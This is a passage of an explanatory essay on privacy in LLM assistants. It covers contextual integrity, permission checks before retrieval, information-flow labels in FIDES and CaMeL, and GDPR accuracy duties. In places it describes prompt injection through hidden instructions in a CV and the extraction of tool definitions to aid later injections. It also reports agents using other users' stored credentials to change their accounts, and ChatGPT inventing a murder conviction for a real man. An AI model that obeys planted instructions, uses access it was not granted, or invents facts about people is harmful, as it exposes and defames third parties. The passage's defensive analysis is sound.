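Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each, 9,000 in all. Every vignette described someone obtaining the user's ChatGPT conversations, with seven details chosen at random, and participants rated how appropriate and how worrying this was. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings. The recipient (for example, a hospital or a technology company), its location, the purpose and the kind of conversation had no detectable effect.

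This result is awkward for contextual integrity, which gives such weight to roles. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may object to such sharing whoever receives the data, or may draw distinctions that the vignettes left out. The first explanation seems plausible, because every scenario involved handing over a person's chatbot conversations, and someone who objects to any such sharing has little reason to rank the recipients. The survey is much weaker evidence that job candidates would not care who read their background reports.

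A survey also measures preferences, which *Position* distinguishes from norms. For example, doctors in the United States must report certain diseases to the health authorities. Some patients would call that inappropriate, but it serves the purposes of health care. *Position* also distinguishes norms from laws, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. It examined nine studies that apply contextual integrity to language models and found that all used laws, preferences or other substitutes for norms, and none assessed whether those substitutes were legitimate.

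### Contested, changing and unjust norms

SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a page about a project that Nissenbaum co-led, attributes differences in privacy norms to differences in institutions. Societies organise their schools, clinics and workplaces differently, so the information flows that serve those institutions differ too. By the same reasoning, norms can change when the institutions do. The page offers this explanation in reply to sceptics who argue that norms differ so much between countries, and even between individuals, that privacy is only a matter of taste.

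A harder objection is that an old, widely accepted custom can be unjust. One of Nissenbaum's examples of a norm is not asking co-workers about their salaries. This norm spares people embarrassment, but it can also help an employer hide for years that it pays women less than men. If the theory were applied mechanically, it would protect that secrecy.

Nissenbaum concedes that the theory is "inherently conservative" before she adds an ethical stage, because it flags every departure from established practice. A breach of a norm is only a *prima facie* violation, which stands until someone shows that the new practice is morally better. That requires asking who gains and who loses, how the practice affects freedom, fairness and the balance of power, and whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of its setting. A company that asked these questions might well decide that its assistant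 should tell staff the salary range for each grade.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis doubts that this stage can do what the theory requires. Diamantis imagines a neutral judge applying the theory to a dispute between a technology company and one of its users. The judge must weigh freedom, democracy, efficiency, wealth and other values, with no ranking among them. The parties may even disagree about the setting. Nissenbaum has compared a search engine to a library, whose readers expect confidentiality, but Google might describe its users as consumers of a service. Diamantis expects the richer and more persistent party to win such arguments over time. Its practices then become the customs that judges use to assess later cases.

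This is a strong argument against using the theory as a general rule for courts, though Diamantis accepts that every rival theory may be worse. It has less force against the verdict on the background check, because the recruiter had promised confidentiality and the assistant clearly broke that promise, with or without a theory of democracy. The worry about power still applies to the company's earlier decision about what to promise. Diamantis also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. Candidates with old convictions are a small group with little say in an employer's hiring customs.

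### Whether anyone can patch a norm

A security engineer may accept all this and still find it useless. If the assistant opens a restricted salary file, the engineer can add the missing check, but a report that it "violated the norms of hiring" may leave the engineer with no code to change and no way to confirm that a fix worked.

The objection is sound while the norm is only a shared understanding. It is much weaker once somebody with authority writes the norm down, because there is then a finite list of flows with a correct answer for each. *Privacy Conductor* demonstrates this with an invented clinic of 24 people and 105 documents, which makes 2,520 pairs of requester and document. Its developers wrote the policy by hand and placed a program that applies it between the model and the documents. The program gave the intended answer for every pair. In 367 pairs, the requester's role allowed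 access to that kind of document, but the requester had no assigned relationship with the person it described. A check on roles alone would have released the document in all 367 cases. When an answer is wrong, an engineer can find the rule or label that caused it and edit that.

A program can still enforce a wrong policy perfectly, as in the Context Kubernetes accident. The design would also miss the background check because it verifies the permissions of the requester but not those of the message's recipient. Alice's assistant could expose a file to Bob for the same reason.

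To catch that mistake, the engineer has to test the message that the manager would receive. One test would put a report containing a distinctive invented conviction in the recruiter's files, ask the assistant to brief the manager, and fail if the conviction appeared in the draft. A second would fail if the draft left out that the candidate had passed, since an assistant that told managers nothing would pass the first test. A third would add a recorded request from the candidate to share the report, and fail if the assistant still withheld it.

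## Keeping secrets out of the context, the view of system designers

The personnel assistant could leak the salary and the background check only because software had already put them in its context. Many system designers therefore assume that anything in the context may reach whoever receives the output. On this assumption, ordinary software has to decide who may have a document before the model reads it. The model may also withhold confidential information, which helps, but the design does not depend on it.

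### Why designers do not leave the decision to the model

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory compare language models with older machines that confused data with commands. A modern processor can check a permission attached to a region of memory to determine whether the bytes there may be run as a program. A well-designed database receives its commands and the user's text through separate channels. A language model has neither safeguard, so it has to judge a passage's authority from the passage itself, which an attacker may have written.

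Bhattarai and Vu turn this into a theorem. If a system distinguishes instructions from data only by their content, then some text exists that would give an attacker a nonzero probability of passing data off as an instruction. The proof is only a sketch and is nearly circular, because it assumes that an attacker can find words that cross any learned boundary. It also doesn't estimate how large the probability is. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would satisfy the theorem and still be safe enough for most offices. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can lower the rate of successful attacks and claim only that it can't guarantee there will be none.

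A simpler argument in the same paper is more persuasive and does not assume an attacker. A file's text rarely shows who may read it, so even a model that nobody could trick would have to get the permissions from somewhere else. Software that already holds those permissions can apply them directly.

*Privacy Conductor* tested how well models can set access permissions themselves. Seven configurations of six models labelled each of the 105 documents from its invented clinic with a sensitivity level and a list of the roles that may read it. The models matched the human-written sensitivity level on 78 to 86 per cent of documents, but the list of roles on only 23 to 80 per cent.

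The developers then let their access program apply the models' labels. Depending on the model, the program released 9 to 64 of the 2,261 flows that the clinic's policy forbids and refused 26 to 100 of the 259 that the policy allows. GPT-5.4 led to the fewest forbidden releases but the most wrong refusals. When the developers repeated the same request five times, 13 to 124 access decisions changed across runs. A majority vote over the five runs did not reliably help, and for one model it produced more wrong releases than any single run had.

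One person wrote the reference labels, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements that two human annotators would also have. That doesn't explain the instability, which the developers measured by comparing each model with itself. Newer models may well classify documents better, but it is harder to see how they could recover an access list that depends on decisions the documents don't record.

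### OWASP's two entries on leaked context

The same assumption appears in guidance for developers. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security advice, released a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August 2026. Two of the ten entries deal with leaks from the context.

*Sensitive Information Disclosure*, in second place, concerns the kind of information that gets out. OWASP's 2025 text for the entry lists personal identifiers, financial details, health records, confidential business data, security credentials and legal documents. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, a guide for phone app developers, describes the risk as a model unintentionally revealing restricted data in its responses, either from its training data or details it received during a user's session. Both the salary from the closed file and the memorised phone number fit this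 description.

*Hidden Context Exposure*, in eighth place, concerns where the information was. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the new edition by the security company Invicti, explains that the entry covers everything in the context window that the end user cannot see, including the system prompt, developers' instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and policy text that the software has retrieved. The entry replaces a narrower one from 2025, *System Prompt Leakage*. According to StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07*, the older entry already warned developers not to consider the system prompt a secret or use it as a security control.

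SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, adds the condition that exposure becomes relevant to security when the hidden material contains or reveals something that materially increases what an attacker can do, such as a password, the logic of an access rule or a tool definition. The wider entry makes a difference for tool definitions. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker extracts the names and parameters of an assistant's tools. No password has leaked and the attacker has broken no access rule, but the attacker now knows which tools and parameters to name in the next prompt injection.

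The severity of a leak ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden context contains and how much the product relies on keeping it secret. Invicti points out that a leaked credential also counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure, so one event can fall under both entries.

The 2026 edition, as Invicti quotes it, advises that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". This makes better sense as a rule that developers should not put anything in the context that must be kept secret from the person who receives the output. Taken literally, the advice would stop a recruiter's assistant from ever opening a background report. Under the narrower rule, the assistant may read the report because the recruiter may read it, as long as the assistant's answer goes only to the recruiter.

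### Checks before the text enters the context

The basic control is to filter retrieval by the requester's permissions. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, write the requirement for stored memories as a formula. Let *q* be a query, *π* the person who makes it, and *M* everything in the memory. The function *Ret* returns the items that the software retrieves, and *scope*(*m*) is the set of people who are currently authorised to receive item *m*. Then, for every query and every person:

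*Ret*(*q*, *π*, *M*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M* : *π* ∈ *scope*(*m*)}

In words, whatever someone asks, retrieval returns only items that this person may have. The wording of the question makes no difference.

*Privacy Conductor* specifies that a search first produces the identifiers of documents that might be relevant. The access program then approves or rejects each one based on its label and the requester's role and assignments, without reading the document or the request. After this check, the software fetches the permitted text and places it in the context. The assistant has no credentials of its own, so it can't open anything the requester couldn't. The order matters because ranking restricted documents before the check could by itself reveal something about their contents.

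Services with several customers also need to keep each customer's, or *tenant's*, data apart, either in separate stores or by checking a tenant's key on every request. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tests this with three invented tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, each with 100 documents. Some of their topics overlap, so a similarity search can easily return the wrong tenant's files. Testers send 300 queries in which a user of one tenant looks for another's documents. The leakage rate is the share of these queries that return at least one unauthorised passage, and each such query counts once however many it returns.

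A tenant check does not separate groups within the same tenant, and an employer's personnel and sales departments usually share one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this gap in a memory store shared by several agents. In 164 test requests, the caller held a valid key for the tenant but asked for a record outside its own narrower scope. Requests that gave the record's identifier succeeded every time, as expected, since the key covers the whole tenant. Searches by meaning leaked in 43.9 per cent of cases, and also failed to find the right record in 4 of the 28 cases where the caller was entitled to it. The lower leakage rate is not very reassuring, because a search presumably leaves out many forbidden records that match the query poorly, and a differently worded query might match them better.

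### Whose memory is it?

Assistants that remember things for many users often keep the memories in one pool, so a note saved while serving Alice can turn up while serving Bob. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied the worst version, in which the note contains a password. It divides the failure into three successive steps: another user's credential reaches the prompt, the agent uses it, and something changes in that user's account. The experiments ran in a simulated environment with 99 users, where agents could log into and modify the users' accounts.

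Agents used other people's credentials mainly when the memory held none of the user's own for the application but did hold somebody else's, worded as if it were the user's record. When the user's own credential was also there, misuse nearly disappeared. The agents apparently took the most plausible credential available. Better wording in the memory might therefore prevent many of these errors, but removing other people's credentials before the model reads the prompt would prevent all of them.

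Designers can put that control in several places. MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, compared three of them in experiments with synthetic users. According to Lin and colleagues, it traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval that returned another person's entries, and found that each of these measures can block the path:

- partitioning the store, so that each user's memories are separate
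- filtering by ownership metadata, so that a search considers only the user's entries
- checking who owns the returned items before they enter the prompt

Any one of the three can be enough, so the choice depends on which mistakes a designer expects. A check on the returned items would catch a fault in the search code that a filter inside the search might miss. None of the three helps if the software recorded the wrong owner when it saved the memory.

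### Authorisation by audience

Who owns a piece of information is a poor guide to whether people would share it in a group. Suppose a recruiter's assistant also takes part in conversations with colleagues. The recruiter tells it privately about a candidate's old conviction, and later discusses the candidate's interview with it and the hiring manager in a shared chat. Both the conviction and the interview count as the recruiter's information, so an ownership check would let the assistant mention the conviction in the shared chat.

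Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes to attach an audience to each memory instead. The audience of a fact *F*, written *Aud*(*F*), is the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. *V*(*C*) is the set of people who can see the current conversation *C*. The software may load the fact only if

*V*(*C*) ⊆ *Aud*(*F*)

so that everyone who is present now was also in the original audience. The conviction has an audience of one, the recruiter, while the shared chat has two viewers, so the conviction stays out. The interview time, which the recruiter and the manager discussed together, has an audience of two, and the assistant can use it later in a private conversation with either of them.

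If the software cannot determine who is present, it treats everyone as present and loads only public facts. It sets the audience from the conversation's membership, regardless of what the text says, so a hidden instruction can't widen its own audience. The instruction can still mislead people who were in that conversation. One of the stores replies "not found" when someone looks up a person or company they aren't allowed to ask about, just as it would for a name it had never recorded, so the refusal does not confirm that a record exists.

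Liu ran the design on 79 synthetic scenarios and found no forbidden facts in the model's context in any of them. In all 16 cases with unclear participants, the software fell back to public facts. Liu acknowledges that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fixed membership test leaks nothing by construction if the code is correct. The comparison systems also leaked by construction. The test gives some assurance that the code follows the rule on the paths it exercised, but it does not measure how often the assistant would leak in an office where the list of participants is sometimes wrong.

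The rule also blocks some harmless messages. If the recruiter tells the manager and the company's lawyer the same fact in separate conversations, the assistant cannot mention it when all three meet, because neither conversation's recorded audience includes all three. Liu accepts this because the software would have to interpret the content to work out who already knows what.

Permissions also change. Liu fixes the audience when the assistant records a fact, whereas Lin and colleagues' formula uses whoever is authorised now. Lin and colleagues suggest testing a project assistant on three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a restricted file, loses it, or loses it and then regains it. A rule based only on the original audience would treat all three alike.

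More seriously, the rule does not account for where the output goes next, and neither does *Privacy Conductor*. If the recruiter asks in a private chat for a draft email to the manager, the recruiter is the only viewer, so the rule still allows the background report into the context. If the software could detect the planned email, it could count the manager as a viewer from the start. But an agent may choose a recipient halfway through a task, after it has read the report.

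### Tracking who may read the output

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and carries them to whatever the data influences. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to work on computer security from 1976 and describes its recent use to enforce fixed rules on the tools that agents call.

Give each item *x* a set of permitted readers, *R*(*x*). If items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ influenced an output, its permitted readers are the people who appear in every one of those sets:

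*R*(output) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to email the manager about tomorrow's interview, and it can draw on three items.

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| The candidate's CV | recruiter, manager, HR director |
| The interview timetable | recruiter, manager, receptionist |
| The background report | recruiter, HR director |

If the assistant reads only the CV and the timetable, the recruiter and the manager are the only people allowed to see both. The email may go to the manager but not to the receptionist, who is not allowed to see the CV. If the assistant also reads the background report, only the recruiter is allowed to see all three documents. If the assistant then calls the email tool with the manager's address, the software compares the address with the list of permitted readers and refuses to send the email.

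The software refuses even if the email states only the time of the interview. It has no record of which words the model took from which item, so it must treat every word as possibly influenced by the report. This caution makes the guarantee possible, because the check works without anyone having to understand the text.

The manager is supposed to learn whether the candidate passed, but the word "passed" comes from the report, so only people permitted to read the report may see it. Someone with authority has to approve an exception, which security researchers call *declassification*. A small program could read the report's result field, output only "passed" or "failed", and add the manager to the permitted readers of that output. The approved code would then implement the company's norm about background checks, which contextual integrity would state in terms of roles and confidence.

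Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. An output then counts as trusted only if everything that influenced it was trusted. A CV from a stranger is untrusted, so the software can refuse to send any email that the agent writes after reading it. A hidden instruction in the CV would then be unable to trigger an email, even if the model followed it.

### FIDES, CaMeL and later designs

An agent's context accumulates, so once the agent reads a stranger's CV or a confidential report, every later step carries that document's label, even if the step is unrelated to it. FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, both address this problem with the *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. A planning model decides which tools to use without reading untrusted data, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning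 for Security and Autonomy* explains that this keeps untrusted material out of the planner's context, which makes the labels less restrictive for the rest of the task.

For the recruiter's email, the software could store the background report under a name such as "report 1" and give the planner only the name. The planner could then have the result extracted from "report 1" and inserted in the email. The report's contents would pass between tools without entering the planner's context, and the software would still check the label on the extracted result before sending the email.

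*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which combines label tracking with a way to hide selected information from the planner. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes prompt-injection attacks, and found that it could complete a wide range of the tasks securely, with a modest loss of utility compared with agents that had no security guarantees. Because AgentDojo is built around attacks, the results are better evidence about hijacked agents than about honest mistakes such as the recruiter's, though a check on the recipient's address would work the same way for both.

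The formal analysis of FIDES covers *explicit* secrecy, which roughly means that protected data does not itself flow into an output that the wrong person can read. Information can also leak through an agent's actions. If the assistant invites the manager to an interview only when a candidate has passed, the invitation reveals the result even if all its text came from the timetable.

CaMeL also separates the flow of commands from the flow of data. Lin and colleagues group it with FIDES and a newer system, PCAS, as designs that restrict how untrusted content can affect an agent's tool use or program flow. They observe that existing defences against prompt injection, including CaMeL, work largely within a single session. An assistant with long-term memory needs labels that persist when it summarises a conversation, saves the summary and reloads it weeks later.

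Bhattarai and Vu propose a design called Trinity, which labels what an agent stores as well as what it outputs. They describe a research group whose agent learns one scientist's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a shared file of useful practices. When another user later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished direction. If the saved methods were labelled, the software could keep them out of that summary. Trinity also limits the model to proposing actions from a fixed list. A separate program allows or denies each proposal based on the user's identity and the labels, and a trusted component carries out the allowed actions. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that someone authorised to send email can still send something harmful.

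### Assistants that need sensitive material

The controls described here let a personnel assistant read whatever the requester may read. When the requester is also the only recipient, the assistant loses nothing useful. The objection that a personnel assistant would be useless without access to personnel files therefore mostly does not apply to these controls.

The complaint is much stronger when a task for one person depends on facts about another. Suppose an HR adviser asks the assistant to plan a team's shifts around an employee's medical appointments and send the rota to the manager, who does not know about the appointments. A tactful human assistant would use the appointments without mentioning them. Under the intersection rule, the manager may not receive the rota because the appointments influenced it.

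One option is for a separate program to read the appointments and output only the hours when the employee is free, which are shared if the HR adviser approves. The manager might still notice that the employee is never free on Tuesday afternoons, but they could notice that from a handwritten rota too.

A model can sometimes do a task that involves a sensitive value without having access to the value itself. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which replaces sensitive passages with labelled placeholders on the user's own device and stores the mapping back to the originals there, so that a model in the cloud can work on the text without receiving them. That is enough for a letter that has to contain someone's address, but probably not for advice that depends on where the address is. Passwords are an easier case, because an agent doesn't need to read a password to log in to a service. SecureFlag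 advises developers to keep credentials in systems that the model doesn't access directly.

System designers cannot divide every task in this way, because in some the useful part is judging what to leave out. Writing a reply to a grieving colleague, for example, may require knowing things that the reply should not repeat. An organisation that wants a model's help with such a reply has to rely on the model's discretion or have a person read the draft before it is sent.

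### Labels that spread

The other common objection is that the set of people allowed to read an agent's output can only shrink as the agent reads more. After hours of work, its context might hold so many restricted items that nobody would be allowed to read what it writes.

An experiment on deletion gives some idea of how fast this can happen. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source visible to the model when it wrote a memory, so that deleting a source also makes every memory derived from it unreadable. Reader labels would spread along the same links. In tests on ten conversations, deleting 1 per cent of the turns erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions at once, but only 3.8 per cent when it had summarised four turns at a time.

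The loss of useful memory followed the same pattern. On a question-answering test scored by F1, which measures how well answers match the correct ones, the system with whole-session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion. The system with four-turn summaries fell from 31.8 to 30.7, so in this test the smaller pieces did no worse even before the deletion. Reader labels would do less damage than deletion, since people allowed to read a restricted memory could still use it. The figures still suggest that the spread depends heavily on how much text the software shows the model at one time, which designers can change.

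Existing systems often control access to information in large units. Liu's assistant shows its summaries of people and companies only to the owner, because a summary may combine facts from several audiences and doesn't record where each fact came from. *Privacy Conductor* labels whole documents, so it can't separate a diagnosis from a billing code in the same record. Smaller units would block less, but somebody has to label them, and the clinic experiment gives little reason to let a model do so without review. Its developers suggest that a model could draft the descriptive labels while an accountable person checks the lists of who may read what.

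Splitting the task also helps. The assistant could write the recruiter's email from only the CV and the timetable, while the small program that extracts the result handles the background report. The manager would then still be permitted to read the email.

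## Harm to the person described, the view of data-protection law

Labels and permission checks protect information that an organisation holds. They would not have stopped the personnel assistant's fifth output, the home address it invented for a named person, because no file contained that address. Data-protection law still applies to the invented address because the law protects the person the data describes.

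The data subject, the person described in the output, often has no protection other than data-protection law. A user who distrusts an assistant can stop using it, and an operator can change its settings or its supplier. The data subject may have no account or contract with the operator or the supplier, and may never see what the assistant wrote. She can lose a job over a false or private statement, whether it came from an attack, an incorrect permission setting or a guess by the model.

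Companies that run these products have difficulty measuring this kind of harm, since the same sentence might ruin one person and leave another indifferent. European law therefore imposes duties on organisations that handle personal data, and gives data subjects rights against them, whether or not harm has been proved.

### The GDPR's main duties

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places most of its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes storing, using and disclosing the data. For the personnel assistant, the controller is normally the employer, even if another company supplies the model.

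Personal data doesn't have to be secret, or even true. A rule requiring personal data to be accurate would make little sense if the definition excluded false statements. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, reads the definition the same way for AI. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) recognises that people may obtain inaccurate personal data from a model because the model inferred it statistically.

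Four duties bear most directly on what the assistant writes.

| Duty | What the controller must do | How the personnel assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for specified purposes and not use it for incompatible ones | It mentions an illness, recorded to arrange cover, in an announcement to the team |
| Accuracy | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for its purpose | It gives an invented address to staff who need to post a contract |
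| Erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases, for instance when the purpose no longer requires it | It still uses notes on a rejected candidate who has validly asked for their deletion |
| Security | Protect data with measures appropriate to the risk | It opens a salary file for an employee who has no permission to read it |

These duties leave room for judgement. An old address may be accurate enough for a record of where someone used to live, but not for sending them a contract. Data subjects can demand that inaccurate data be corrected, but the right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. Security measures need only be appropriate given the risk, the cost and the available technology, so a single leak does not by itself prove that the employer broke the security rule.

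### When an employer must report a leak

A *personal data breach* is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. It can be accidental, so it doesn't require an attacker. Disclosing the salary from the closed file fits the definition even if the employee asked out of idle curiosity.

The background check is harder to classify. If the recruiter's duty of confidence was one of the company's safeguards for the report, sending it to the manager was probably an unauthorised disclosure. The company might reply that the manager belonged to the hiring team, and that the assistant's mistake was sending more than the manager needed. That would still be a problem under the GDPR's data minimisation requirement, but not necessarily a breach of security.

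A controller that becomes aware of a breach must tell the regulator without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must normally also tell the people affected. There are exceptions, for instance if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it need not report.

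Judging a leak by its harm to the person described can lead to a different result from a vendor's severity rating. An employer might have to report the leak of a rejected applicant's medical note, and tell the applicant, even if the leak did the business little damage.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, controllers would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor welcomed the change. An employer might then not have to report one leaked salary, though it would still have to protect salaries.

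The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes this as clarifying when data can count as non-personal "for a given entity". White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition in the position they agreed in October 2026.

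None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour rule and the current definition remain in force. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament still has to settle its own position and that its talks have paused over divisions in the largest party group.

The member states' text also contains an article on using personal data for AI. The Vienna privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this article would make almost any such use lawful without consent. White describes the changes more neutrally, as clarifying the legal grounds while still requiring safeguards. On either reading, the article concerns whether a company may process the data at all, which is separate from the duty to keep the data accurate.

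### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Regulators agree that the GDPR can apply to a model's output, but they disagree about whether it applies to the model itself. The answer affects what a data subject can demand. If the model's parameters contain personal data, merely storing the model is processing, and a data subject might ask for her data to be removed from it. If the parameters don't contain personal data, she can make demands only about the model's input and output.

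The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that models store no personal data. A name such as "Mia Müller" enters the model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records how such fragments tend to follow one another across the whole body of text. On this view, the tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü" is a fact about German rather than about a woman called Mia Müller.

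The paper compares these fragments with what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those serves to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, a function that fragments and their statistical relationships don't have.

Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce personal details from their training data. The Hamburg Commissioner replies that a plausible detail may match the training data by coincidence, and that the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. The 25 million queries in one experiment cost only about $200, but the Commissioner points out that this figure excludes the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of training data.

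The EDPB reached a different conclusion five months later, in answer to questions from the Irish regulator. In its view, information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and can still relate to them, even in mathematical form. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Whoever assesses this must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should decide case by case, but a model designed to supply personal data from its training set cannot count as anonymous.

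Hamburg's argument from fragments is weak. An ordinary text file also stores Mia Müller's name as numbers that stand for small pieces of text, each of which occurs in unrelated words. The file is about her because of how the pieces are arranged. The Commissioner rejects a similar comparison, with encryption, because nobody can restore the whole training set from a model, but a single recovered fact about one person is personal data.

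The argument about effort is better, though it depends on the person and the use. *Language models with and without personal data*, an article from the Swiss law firm VISCHER, treats the prompt as the means of identification, so the test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to type it in a given application. Anyone can get the name of the head of the Swiss data-protection authority by asking a chatbot, but extracting a private person's phone number may take a skilled attacker. A model might therefore contain personal data about well-known people and, for practical purposes, none about most others.

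Not all regulators have followed Hamburg. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, accepted in October 2024 that someone may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The Danish authority, by contrast, had compared a model to a statistical report, which contains no personal data if it gives only aggregate results. The EDPB's opinion did not end the disagreement. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and expects national regulators to diverge.

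The two views have different consequences for companies that use models trained by other developers. In Hamburg's view, a developer's unlawful training does not affect whether a customer's later use is lawful. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the customer to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB accepts that the earlier violation should not affect the model's operation.

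Assembly Bill 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2024 to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view. But the Act excludes much publicly available information, and its right to correction covers inaccurate information that a business "maintains". An address that a model makes up afresh for each answer may not count as maintained, so the GDPR probably gives a person a stronger claim against invented details.

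### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

The best-known complaints about false output come from noyb. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes the first, a 2024 complaint about a person's date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

The second case is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and had received a 21-year sentence. All of this was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. These correct details make it difficult to argue that the story was about another man with the same name. It is unclear how ChatGPT came to combine them with an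 invented crime.

In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data-protection authority that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule. Holmen wants the authority to fine the company, and GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. noyb also argued that a small notice warning of possible mistakes does not excuse false statements about people. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer repeated the story, which noyb attributed to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet, but this did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

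Regulators have been slow to rule on complaints about ChatGPT. Poland's authority opened an investigation in September 2023 and had not reached a decision by March 2025, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). Italy's authority did fine OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, on grounds that included the legal basis for training and a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the authority. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

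### The invented address

The accuracy rule also applies to inventions less dramatic than the story about Holmen. Suppose a member of staff asks the personnel assistant for a new employee's home address to post her contract. Her record has no address, and the assistant makes one up. The answer is personal data because it relates to an identified person, and it is inaccurate for the purpose of posting a letter. If the employer took no reasonable steps to prevent such inventions, it has probably broken the accuracy rule. It has not had a personal data breach, because nobody lost, altered or gained access to the data it was protecting.

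That changes if someone posts the contract, because a stranger may then read the employee's real salary and date of birth. The employer may have a breach to report, even though the assistant disclosed no secret.

The employee can ask for correction, but the dispute about models affects how far that right extends. Even the Hamburg Commissioner accepts that people can demand the correction or erasure of a chatbot's false output about them. The employer can put the right address in her record and delete the wrong one from the saved conversation. But if her rights cover only the output, nobody has to change the model, which may generate another false address the next time the record is blank.

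### Can a system that generates text statistically comply?

OpenAI's answer about the date of birth points to a general objection that if a language model writes whatever is statistically likely, it cannot meet a duty of accuracy. A clerk can correct the birth-date field in a database, but a language model has no such field. The Hamburg Commissioner observes that developers cannot adjust particular parameters without risking the model's overall functioning.

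In a report of May 2024, the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT said that technical impossibility does not justify non-compliance, and that warning users about unreliable answers is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy rule. However, the GDPR requires only reasonable steps, which can include software outside the model, and does not require every sentence to be true.

The objection fails for the personnel assistant because the employer has a record of addresses. Software can look up the right one and insert it in the answer, or report that there is none if the field is blank. An engineer can check this by blanking the field in a test record and asking for the address many times.

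The objection is more serious for a general chatbot, which has no authoritative record of most people it might describe. Searching the web helps when reliable pages exist, but a private person may have none. Blocking a name stops a known falsehood, but it also suppresses true statements and affects everyone else with that name. It works only after somebody has noticed the falsehood, and the data subject may learn of it later than everyone else.

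A provider could still train its chatbot to decline factual questions about private individuals unless it has a source for the answer. Users would lose some correct answers, and a few made-up ones would get through. But it is reasonable to accept these drawbacks to avoid false accusations of murder, and a provider that refused to do so would have trouble showing that it had taken every reasonable step.

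## Do leaks need an attacker? Incidents in deployed products

Under data-protection law, an accidental disclosure is a breach, but security researchers mostly look for attacks. In the best-documented attacks on deployed assistants, researchers proved that they could take a user's data, and the vendor fixed the flaw with no known victims. An ordinary caching fault showed real customers' details to strangers without any attack.

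### EchoLeak, an attack by email

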